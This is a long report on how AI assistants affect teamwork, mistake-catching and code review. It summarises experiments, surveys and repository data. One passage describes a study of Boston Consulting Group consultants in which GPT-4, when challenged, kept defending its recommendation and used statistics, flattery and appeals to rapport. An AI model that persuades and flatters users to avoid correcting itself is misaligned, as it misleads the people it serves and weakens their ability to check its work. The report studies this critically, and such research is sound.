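The best experimental evidence on whether an assistant can stand in for a colleague comes from the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, analysed the work of 791 employees who each spent a day between May and July 2024 developing a proposal for a real problem in their own business unit, such as baby care or grooming. (A working paper gave the number as 776, which is how many provided complete data.)

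The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from a commercial department, and they worked together online. Those with AI used GPT-4, or GPT-4o in the July sessions, and got an hour of training. Experts rated the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced.

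| | Proposals | Average quality, compared with working alone without AI (standard deviations) | Share rated in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Compared with people who had neither AI nor a partner, those working alone with AI received ratings about 9.6% higher, and pairs without AI received ratings 6.3% higher. The gap between solo workers with AI and pairs without it could easily be due to chance. Giving AI to a pair raised quality by 0.15 standard deviations, which could also be due to chance (p = 0.24).

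For someone who already had AI, a human partner added almost nothing to the average quality of proposals. But pairs with AI produced a top proposal about twice as often as individuals with AI, although this difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Procter & Gamble cared most about these top proposals, because a single successful product can pay for many failed ones. Looking only at average quality could therefore understate the value of a second person.

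Among people working alone without AI, those from research and development tended to propose technical solutions, while those from commercial departments focused on the market. With AI, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical. AI also helped employees who rarely developed new products do about as well alone as pairs without AI that included someone who did this work regularly.

One would hope for this balance from an assistant that gives people access to other specialisms. But many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals, so the balance may have come more from the AI's text than from users taking a broader view. A chemist could submit a sensible paragraph about pricing without having learned to recognise a bad one. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ask whether AI leads to lasting knowledge or only to temporary access to it.

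### Better ideas, worse choices

Everyone in the experiment wrote down five ideas and chose one to develop. The five ideas were better on average with AI. But people with AI picked their best idea only about 37% of the time, whether or not they had a partner, while pairs without AI did so about 50% of the time. Picking at random would succeed 20% of the time. People with AI still chose better ideas overall, because they had better ones to choose from.

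Choosing between ideas requires people to see what is wrong with a proposal, which makes it closer to catching mistakes than coming up with ideas is. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that an AI tends to approve of its user's proposals, whereas a colleague raises objections. They also suggest that people may understand an idea less well if they didn't think of it themselves.

Another result seems to weaken the first explanation. Participants with AI were 9 percentage points less likely than those working alone without it to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10%, so the AI's approval apparently didn't make them overconfident. But they were judging their proposals against other participants', and people can doubt a proposal and still be too attached to it. It is also unclear how many asked the AI to help them choose.

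The experiment did not measure whether anyone caught a mistake. The researchers planted no errors, and the proposals had no right answer to check them against. The closest measure is probably the experts' rating of each proposal's feasibility, which did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The researchers also transcribed the pairs' conversations, which could be used to count how often one partner corrected the other's mistaken assumption, with and without AI, but the published results don't include such a count.

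A one-day workshop also could not show what happens to a team over time. Most of the partners barely knew each other, so they had little shared knowledge to lose. Someone who works alone with AI for a day loses one conversation, but after a year of this they may no longer know what the other department is doing.

### Would people still ask for help?

Using AI for a task seems to make people somewhat less inclined to involve a colleague. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 office workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation due the same day. Each read about ten scenarios, most of which involved using AI, and rated how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback.

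On a five-point scale, these ratings were 0.24 points lower when the scenario involved AI, equivalent to about one person in four lowering their answer by a point. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41), followed by getting feedback on a draft (0.26). The drops for seeking reassurance about one's own judgement (0.17) and looking something up (0.12) were smaller and could be due to chance.

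The drop was not largest for looking things up, even though an assistant does this well, because participants were already the least inclined to ask a colleague about facts and their inclination had less room to fall. The drop for drafts matters more for catching mistakes. If people show a draft only to an assistant, its check replaces a colleague's instead of adding to it.

The ratings were also 0.31 points lower when the AI conversation was private than when colleagues could see it. Since half of the AI scenarios were private and half were shared, the two results together imply a drop of about 0.39 points with a private assistant and about 0.09 with a shared one. This agrees with the prediction from sociotechnical theory that a shared assistant would displace fewer questions. Participants said that a visible conversation saved them from explaining the problem and showed that they had already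 tried to solve it. But the colleague may then have to read a long AI conversation to find the question.

It made no significant difference whether the AI only helped or did the whole task, or whether it could read the company's own documents.

These are intentions in imagined situations, and people may act differently in real ones. Chow and colleagues recruited only people who used AI at work at least a few times a week and didn't distrust it, so the results may not apply to more sceptical workers. The first scenario each person saw never involved AI. The researchers adjusted for a gradual decline in ratings over the ten scenarios, but this wouldn't remove an effect specific to the first one, such as people being unusually keen at the start.

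### What people say has changed

Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* that half of the workers in their 47-country survey said they used AI instead of collaborating with colleagues. The survey included 32,352 workers, and the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* dates it to between November 2024 and January 2025. Somebody who did this once would count the same as somebody who does it every day. Many workers also hide their use of AI, so their colleagues may not know why they get fewer questions.

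In June and July 2026, MyIQ, a company that sells intelligence tests and cognitive training, surveyed more than 22,000 employees. According to FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, 74% of those who regularly used AI now asked it questions they would once have asked a colleague, and 59% of workers asked for second opinions less often. Forty-six percent said they knew less about how their colleagues think and approach problems.

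That last figure comes closest to showing that transactive memory has weakened, but it is weak evidence because it measures how well people feel they know their colleagues, which they could overestimate or underestimate. Remote work or staff turnover could also have contributed, and MyIQ says the survey doesn't establish that AI was the cause. The increase from half of workers to 74% doesn't show a trend either, because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

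Salomon and colleagues followed 30 software developers for 5 to 12 days, asking them about their work as they did it and again at the end of the day, and then surveyed 131 others. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does GenAI change when and how teammates talk to each other?*, 51% of those surveyed asked AI for technical help they would once have sought from a person.

Developers took some kinds of question to AI and others to colleagues. For example, 71% consulted AI about how to implement an algorithm, while 65% asked colleagues to clarify business rules or requirements. This division makes sense, since colleagues are more likely to know things about the business that nobody has written down. But it works only if developers recognise when a technical question depends on that knowledge.

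*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar change among the company's own staff. In August 2025, when its best available models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. People now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues, but about half said their team's collaboration hadn't changed.

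One employee's account suggests how people could take most of their questions to an assistant and still ask colleagues about as many as before. This employee asked far more questions than before, and 80% to 90% of them went to Claude. Suppose someone used to ask colleagues 10 questions a week and now asks 50 in total. If 80% go to Claude, colleagues still get 10. If 90% do, they get 5. So you can't tell how much contact people have lost from the share of questions that goes to an assistant, unless you also know how many questions they ask.

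Anthropic sells Claude, and its staff are unusually keen users who knew their answers weren't anonymous. They may therefore have exaggerated the benefits, which makes their complaints about losing contact with colleagues more informative. One employee, who enjoyed working with people, found it "sad that I 'need' them less now".

### What the records show

People can misjudge how often they used to ask for help, so it would be useful to compare their messages before and after they got an assistant. The closest studies so far use records of how people use office software. For *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft researchers worked with firms to randomly choose which employees got Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Those with access spent about 12 fewer minutes a week reading email, a 7% drop, partly because they opened fewer messages.

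*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports that employees with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email over six months. Using Copilot in at least half of the weeks reduced email time by more than 3.5 hours a week. Habits that people could change on their own shifted more than those that required coordination with colleagues.

These trials observed behaviour and assigned access at random, so they are stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the surveys. But they don't show that people asked each other fewer questions. An employee who reads a summary of a long email thread opens fewer messages but may still answer every question in it. The smaller change in coordinated work could mean that colleagues kept talking as before, or only that teams take longer than six months to change their habits.

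Anthropic also analysed 200,000 transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code, which show what people asked the AI but not what they asked each other. To measure how much an assistant replaces colleagues, researchers would need to randomise access to it, count the questions each person sends to each colleague, and test every few months whether team members can still name the right expert. The count would miss conversations in the corridor, where some of the most useful questions probably come up.

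For now, ideas about what happens over several years depend on models. The McCombs School of Business's *AI: Not Always a Team Player* describes simulations in which AI raised a team's productivity to 12.5 times its starting level. Productivity began to fall after six months, and three years later it was only three times the starting level, largely because people had specialised and no longer communicated well. These figures depend on assumptions about how people learn and communicate, so they shouldn't be read as a forecast for real teams. But they illustrate how an experiment lasting a day, or even six months, could find a benefit that later shrinks.

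### Juniors and their seniors

Junior staff have the most questions, so mentoring is likely to change more than other contact between colleagues. For *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI in the Creativity* (2026), Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson interviewed 13 software professionals at four companies that February. One intern said they asked AI instead of colleagues and so worked mostly alone. Another thought asking AI was considerate because it saved more experienced people from answering basic questions. A test team leader with 14 years of experience thought that people now shared less of their experience, and that sharing it "makes us learn much more".

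When a junior employee asks an assistant instead of a senior colleague, the junior still gets an answer, and perhaps a more patient explanation than a busy colleague would have given. But the senior no longer finds out what the junior doesn't understand. A senior who hears the same question from three new employees in a month may realise that the documentation is wrong. If all three ask a private assistant instead, they each get help, but the documentation doesn't get corrected.

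A senior engineer at Anthropic regretted that junior colleagues came to them with fewer questions, but thought the juniors were getting better answers and learning faster. That may be right, but Anthropic did not test what the juniors had learned. Some employees worried that they were learning less, because solving a problem by hand used to teach them things about the system that they hadn't set out to learn. One employee could once recall such details instantly when talking with teammates, but now had to ask the AI.

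Asking the assistant instead of a colleague could also weaken a team's transactive memory because the experts may know less, even if people still know who they are. Someone who goes to an expert for a second opinion could get an answer from the same assistant they have already asked, and mistake it for an independent check.

### Questions that would have gone unasked

Asking an assistant doesn't always replace asking a colleague. Often people would otherwise have guessed, searched the web or given up, because a question takes the other person's time and may make the asker look incompetent. In Salomon and colleagues' survey, 62% of developers said they found it easier to ask AI because they didn't have to fear embarrassment. A new employee who would never have asked a manager what an abbreviation means can now find out before misusing it in a report.

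Colleagues may also get more uninterrupted time, but the evidence is mixed. The developers Salomon et al. followed reported fewer interruptions as they worked, but in a later survey, 28% of respondents agreed that interruptions had fallen and 32% disagreed.

A clearer gain is that people can do more work outside their own specialism, which can bring colleagues together as well as keep them apart. One Anthropic engineer said that building something, scheduling meetings and revising it used to take a couple of weeks, but could become a working session of a couple of hours with colleagues there to comment. The assistant did the building, and people had more chance to object while changes were still easy to make. Another engineer, who normally worked on the parts of software that users don't see, built a complex user interface with Claude and surprised the designers with it. The result was better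 than the engineer could have managed alone, but the designers saw it only after it was built, too late to prevent the work if they had known of a problem with the plan.

An assistant can also prepare people for a conversation. A developer quoted in *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a study of small and medium-sized Italian software firms, had better discussions with colleagues after exploring an unfamiliar topic with ChatGPT or Copilot. Someone who already knows the basics can use a colleague's time for harder questions. But they may also arrive with a finished plan and ask only about its details, so the colleague has less reason to question its premise.

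Research-Driven Engineering Leadership recommends that teams agree on a rule, such as asking AI first about general technical matters and asking colleagues about whatever needs context. This would save time, and new employees would know when they are welcome to interrupt. But the analyst with the column of prices could follow the rule and still convert prices that were already in euros, because the question didn't seem to need context.

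A team could instead use the assistant for answers but still have people tell each other what they are trying to do. The analyst might mention at the morning meeting that the supplier's prices need converting, which takes ten seconds and gives the one person who remembers the phone call a chance to speak. Some teams also question the assistant together. One engineer told Ribeiro and colleagues that somebody will often stop a group discussion to consult ChatGPT. Everyone then hears the question and the answer, and anyone who knows the question is wrong can say so.

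## Can people catch the assistant's mistakes?

Colleagues who consult an assistant together can fail to catch its mistakes in two ways. In an error of commission, they accept something incorrect from the assistant. In an error of omission, they let a problem through because the assistant didn't flag it. For example, a pharmacist might ignore an odd dose because the software gave no warning.

An assistant's omissions are probably harder to catch than its wrong answers, because people have to look for a problem that nobody has mentioned. Researchers also know less about omissions, since most experiments show people a wrong answer and record whether they accept it.

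### Arguing with the assistant

An obvious way to check an assistant's answer is to question it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) employees who questioned GPT-4's answers. Their task was to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts.

When the consultants asked for a justification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 tended to argue further for its original recommendation instead of correcting it. At first it added statistics. If a consultant kept pushing, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and recommend checking facts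 outside the chat. A longer justification may make people feel that they have checked the answer, although the same system produced both.

*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants at 244. Both figures could be right if 244 people did the task and 72 of them questioned the answers, but neither account states this.

The study is a poor guide to current assistants because it used the 2023 version of GPT-4, as Stephen Downes points out on his personal website. Downes also doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, some of the answers GPT-4 defended may have been reasonable. An assistant that changed its answer whenever somebody expressed doubt would be no easier to check. To test a newer model, researchers could have people challenge both right and wrong answers and count how often the model changes each.

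Some people don't question the assistant's answers at all. The BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's think tank, reports that participants who used GPT-4 for business problem solving did 23% worse than those who didn't. Even participants who had been warned that the tool might give wrong answers, though not which ones, didn't challenge its output.

### What people catch and what they miss

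In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured how many errors people catch in a simpler task. They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked them whether each figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control which ones were wrong.

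People caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for a valid figure. Tossing a coin would have caught half, so many of these figures must have looked right to them. If assistants make fewer simple slips as they improve, a larger share of the remaining errors may be of this kind.

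Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also raised fewer false alarms. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for those who only had to click. Requiring a correction didn't make people less accurate, but it would still be a bad choice wherever a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm.

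People with a more negative view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no clear difference.

These participants did short tasks for pay and had little at stake. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, note that automation bias depends on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports this. The review found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four, and the evidence was much weaker, or absent, when experts did a task from their own job.

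Experts can miss an AI's mistakes too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with estimates from an image-analysis AI, not a generative assistant. Their average error fell from 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the level that a common genetic test requires. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (7%), an expert moved from the correct side to the wrong one, in line with an incorrect AI estimate. In 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one, in line with a correct AI estimate. The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but slightly more of the changes that could affect a patient's test were for the worse than for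 the better.

The 7% is a share of all judgements, including those where the AI was right, so experts must have accepted a larger share of its wrong estimates. But some experts might have changed their minds anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI. With a ten-second limit, these harmful reversals were no more frequent, but they left estimates further from the truth (27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without the limit).

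### Checking against the file

The most encouraging results come from a legal task. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, a US court can grant the creditor a default judgment, but staff must first check the paperwork. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students review 12 real cases each. Some worked alone, while others had an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that judged whether the case met each of seven legal requirements and highlighted the supporting passages in the file.

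Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate (a gain of 5.3 percentage points) and 25.9% faster. They accepted some of its mistakes but caught most. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, although these differences could be due to chance.

The results also give some indication of whether people overlooked defects. Each group completed 204 reviews, which contained 89 failed requirements. Based on the published catch rates, students without AI found 67 of these and students with AI found 75. The group with AI made about 76 more correct decisions overall, but only 8 of those were extra defects found, and the rest were false alarms avoided.

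Six of those eight concerned one requirement, that the creditor not ask for more than in the original complaint. For the debtor's address, students with AI found 12 of 19 defects, and students without it found 13. These numbers are too small to show whether the assistant made people overlook anything. The comparison may also favour the assistant slightly, because students without AI were slower and the system marked any requirement a student hadn't reached within ten minutes as satisfied.

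These students may have done well because the highlighted passages let them compare most recommendations with the file in seconds. But Worledge and colleagues didn't test a version without citations, so their experiment can't show how much the citations helped.

Some evidence supports the sociotechnical prediction that people catch a smaller share of an assistant's mistakes when it makes fewer of them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, it made no difference to later judgements whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, but three suggestions may be too few to make people complacent.

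### Teams with two AI advisers

A team that uses two AI systems can compare their answers. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied how this works in quiz tournaments. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams of up to three people, and each team chose two AI advisers per game from a pool of 16, which ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw each AI's answer with an explanation and a confidence score, and then gave a final answer.

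The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. They would have scored at most 78% by only following the AIs, even if they had known which AI to follow on each question. They abandoned a correct answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time.

Teams switched answers 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one of them was right. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams that had been right gave up their answer in more than 10% of cases.

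Teams did worst when one AI repeated their own wrong answer and the other AI gave the right one. They failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time in this situation, although missed opportunities to correct a wrong answer were rare overall (3.9%). The first AI's agreement must have looked like confirmation. But a question that misleads people may mislead an AI for the same reason, in which case its agreement is weak evidence.

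When the AIs disagreed and one was right, teams also learned to pick that one more often, going from 27% of cases to 75% over the tournament. Quiz players soon find out whether they were right, but a team at work may not discover a mistake for months.

Everyone in the tournament played in a team, so it can't show whether teams catch more AI mistakes than individuals do. The Procter & Gamble experiment compared teams with individuals, but on choosing ideas rather than finding errors. Among people using AI, those with a partner chose no better than those working alone.

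Researchers could directly test whether discussion helps people catch an assistant's mistakes by giving the same flawed AI answers to individuals and to groups of three. They should also compare each group with the combined results of three people who check separately, because three people will usually find more errors than one even if they never speak. If the separate checkers together find more errors than the group, people in the group are probably noticing errors and then keeping quiet or being talked out of them.

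### Why a second check may add little

Suppose one check misses 10% of errors and a second misses 20%. If the checks are independent, both miss only 2% (0.1 × 0.2). But the second check often misses the same errors as the first. If p and q are the chances that each check misses an error, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss it = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q)).

The first term is the result if the checks are independent, and the second adds the effect of their correlation. In this example the square root is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so each 0.1 of correlation adds 1.2 percentage points.

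| Correlation | Errors both checks miss, out of 1,000 | Errors the second check catches, out of the 100 the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.67 | 100 | 0 |

If the two checks' misses have a correlation of 0.5, four times as many errors get past both checks as a manager who assumed independence would expect. At 0.67, the highest correlation possible here, the second check catches no errors that the first missed.

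Two people's misses can be correlated even if they never talk to each other, because some errors are harder for everyone to catch. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of the easiest errors and 31% of the hardest. If a report had equal numbers of each, one person would miss 43.5% of them on average. Two people working separately would both miss the same 25.4%, compared with 18.9% (43.5% squared) if their misses were uncorrelated. The difference in difficulty alone would produce a correlation of 0.26.

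The correlation will be higher if both reviewers have read the same persuasive explanation from an assistant, or if the second knows that the first has already approved the work. A second check can do harm if people rely on it. If the first reviewer relaxes and misses 15% instead of 10%, two checks with a correlation of 0.5 together miss 10.1%, slightly more than the 10% the first reviewer would have missed by working carefully alone.

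### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The researchers who studied the BCG consultants recommend using a separate AI to criticise an assistant's output. How much this helps depends on whether the two AIs make different mistakes.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of 400 comparisons. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two models are each wrong 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 means that the second repeats about 60% of the first one's errors, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

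Choosing another company's model didn't help much. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42 on this set, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation was 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a small open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run.

But the small models were wrong about a third of the time. On this set, a vote among six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second set, about safety, the mixed group did better (71.3% compared with 68.0%). A checker that makes different mistakes therefore helps only if it is also accurate enough.

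Some of the shared errors may come from mistakes in the reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, every model that answers correctly will be marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the reference answers hardly affected the correlation among their small models. But leading models make so few errors that even a few wrong reference answers could account for a sizeable share of them.

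Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, whereas an estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models would be about 2%. The same average correlation can come from many small overlaps in errors or from a few problems that every model gets wrong, and in the second case a whole panel of checkers is wrong. The exact rate is uncertain because it is based on only 17 such problems.

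*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger overlap, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But the human figures come from earlier research. A fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions, because an event that nobody could have predicted makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

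### Deciding before seeing the answer

A person who has read an assistant's answer isn't an independent check on it. In one study, pathologists gave the AI almost as much weight in their final estimates (0.44) as their own earlier judgement (0.55). One remedy is for people to write down their own answer before seeing the assistant's.

Kahn and colleagues used this order in a May 2025 experiment with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The cadets identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They judged when to rely on the algorithm better than 702 members of the public did. Training may have helped, but the cadets also differed from the public in other ways. The quiz teams also answered first and rarely gave up a correct answer.

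However, everyone in both studies decided before seeing the AI's answer, so neither study shows what would have happened if they had seen it first. Deciding first may also have a disadvantage. The quiz suggests that once people have committed to a wrong answer, an AI that agrees with them gives them another reason to keep it.

Team members could each write down an answer before seeing the assistant's or each other's. This would fit with the hidden-profile experiments, in which people did better when they didn't know what the others preferred. It is harder with a long report, because the team would have to write the report itself first. But before opening the report, the team could list the risks it expects to find there. Members could then easily see which of those risks are missing, which makes the list one of the few defences against errors of omission.

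Another remedy is to ask the assistant to argue for more than one answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people and the June 2023 version of GPT-4, on questions that the model answered correctly 75% of the time. Half of the participants read its arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. They did better than the other half when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

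The lack of an overall gain shows a difficulty that grows as assistants improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake. Suppose an assistant gets 95 of 100 answers right. A remedy that leads people to reject three of the five wrong answers, but also four of the 95 right ones, makes them less accurate than if they had accepted everything. The remedy may still be worth using, because a false alarm often leads only to a second look, while a missed error can harm a patient.

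## What happens to review between colleagues when AI produces the work?

Most checks of a colleague's work leave no record. Software is an exception because many teams practise code review, in which someone other than the author examines a change before the team accepts it. The author submits the change as a "pull request" on a platform such as GitHub, where reviewers can comment on individual lines, ask for corrections or approve it. The platform stores all of this, so researchers can compare how people reviewed each other's work before and after AI began writing much of it.

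### What code review is for

Code reviewers look for defects. If a developer changes how an online shop calculates discounts, a reviewer might ask what happens when the basket is empty, and so prevent a crash. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) points out that review also spreads knowledge and helps newcomers learn the code. Whoever reviews the discount code learns how it works and can fix it while the author is on holiday. The author may learn that another team has already solved the same problem.

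A colleague who approves a change also shares responsibility for it with the author, and both should be able to explain it. If an AI reviewed the change instead, only the author would know how the discounts work, even if the AI found every defect. If an AI wrote the code too, no one on the team would know.

### Half the time for each change

A team that spends 40 hours a week reviewing 80 changes has 30 minutes for each. If AI doubles the output to 160 changes and the reviewing hours stay the same, each change gets 15 minutes. To keep the 30 minutes, the team would need another 40 hours a week, about one full-time reviewer. Otherwise people have to read faster or leave some changes unread.

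Open-source projects, whose code and reviews anyone can see, show signs of this pressure. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. Their October 2026 analysis compares the first quarter of 2024, before AI tools that write whole code changes were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

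Among 337 regular contributors, the median number of lines of code submitted per quarter rose 183%, from about 6,300 to 17,700. It rose 202% among those who visibly used AI and 132% among the others, some of whom probably used it without leaving a trace.

Another person still reviewed most of these changes. When every change counted equally, the share reviewed stayed close to 80% for changes with no sign of AI and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of it. But the busiest repositories dominate that average. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted each repository by its number of regular contributors, the gap disappeared, with both shares at about 78% in June 2026. A few very busy projects therefore probably account for most of the gap.

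Accounts that submit changes in bulk are a clearer exception. Bodkin and colleagues separately examined 42 accounts with at least 300 accepted changes in a single quarter. By June 2026, people reviewed only 20% of these accounts' changes, compared with about half in early 2024. In repositories that were active throughout, the share was 44%, so part of the drop comes from newer projects.

The number of comments fell much more than the share of changes reviewed. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines dropped to 46% of their early-2024 level for changes without detected AI and to 36% for changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign of reduced attention. Readers can also use their published totals to calculate how much of the drop comes from longer changes.

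| Changes that a person reviewed | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in lines | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments per change, while changes grew 65% longer, and those involving AI more than doubled in length. Most of the drop in comments per line therefore comes from longer changes. Some of the added code may be wordy or automatically generated and need little discussion, and AI reviewers may have dealt with minor points before a person looked. Still, reviewers commented less on each change even though a longer change usually gives them more to question.

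### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the best record of what happens inside a company. The study followed 802 developers at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling accepted code changes per engineer within a year. Developers could use the AI tools Cursor and Claude Code without spending limits, and by April 2026 AI wrote about 90% of the changes.

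The average developer went from 21 changes a month to 44. AI may not have caused all of the increase, since the company didn't assign the tools at random. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same months and cautiously estimated that using AI multiplied output by about 1.5.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61. If a reviewer once had 30 minutes for a typical change and now has 15, the time available for each line has fallen from 51 seconds to 15.

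As output grew, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. We can combine these shares with the growth in output to estimate roughly how many of the extra changes were reviewed.

| For every 100 changes before the target | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
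| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes that people commented on grew about as much as the number of people reviewing. But nine times as many changes went through without any human review. AI reviewers made up for much of this, reviewing 84% of changes, up from 19%.

Yet developers didn't revert a larger share of the changes. Reverting means undoing a change the team has already accepted, often because it broke something. The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon afterwards. In the week after submitting such a change, developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository, but also about 5 points more likely to submit a new feature. The extra bug fixes therefore seem to reflect a general increase in activity rather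 than more mistakes to repair.

This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The AI reviewers may have caught the problems people no longer looked for, or many of the comments people stopped making may not have been the kind that prevented serious defects.

But counting reversions can miss many bugs, because developers often fix a bug with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold at this company, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. Reversions per developer also grew about 1.4-fold, so users may have encountered more broken changes even though these were a smaller fraction of the total.

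A count of reversions misses defects that nobody has noticed. It has the same weakness as the error counts on Edmondson's wards, since a team that reads less of its own code may find fewer of its mistakes. Reversions also don't show whether the code has become harder to maintain, or whether anyone could still explain it.

### Too much to read, or too polished?

Agarwal and colleagues looked for developers' own explanations in blog posts and Reddit discussions. They used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the claims in a sample of 3,100 documents, mostly from 2025 and 2026. They then worked out by hand how the claimed causes and effects were connected.

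Many developers blame weak reviews on the amount of code. They say reviewers skim when there is too much to read, and lose the motivation to review well after hours of reading AI-written code. Others blame the code's appearance. Clumsy code used to be a sign that its author might not have understood the problem, but AI-written code usually looks tidy even when it is wrong, and one developer said this "polish can lower the reviewer's guard".

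Another complaint is that nobody can explain why AI-written code is the way it is. A colleague who wrote the code for discounts can explain that an odd-looking line handles returned goods. If an AI wrote that line, the person who submitted it may not know what it is for, so the reviewer has to work that out.

These are opinions, often from enthusiasts, critics or companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of the posts. But the explanations lead to different predictions. Reviewers would pay less attention to all changes if the main problem is their workload, but mainly to AI-written ones if it is the polish of AI-written work.

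The records fit the workload explanation better. In the open-source projects, comments per change fell by the same amount whether or not there were signs of AI. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI-written changes were as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. After adjustment for size, the AI-written changes also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

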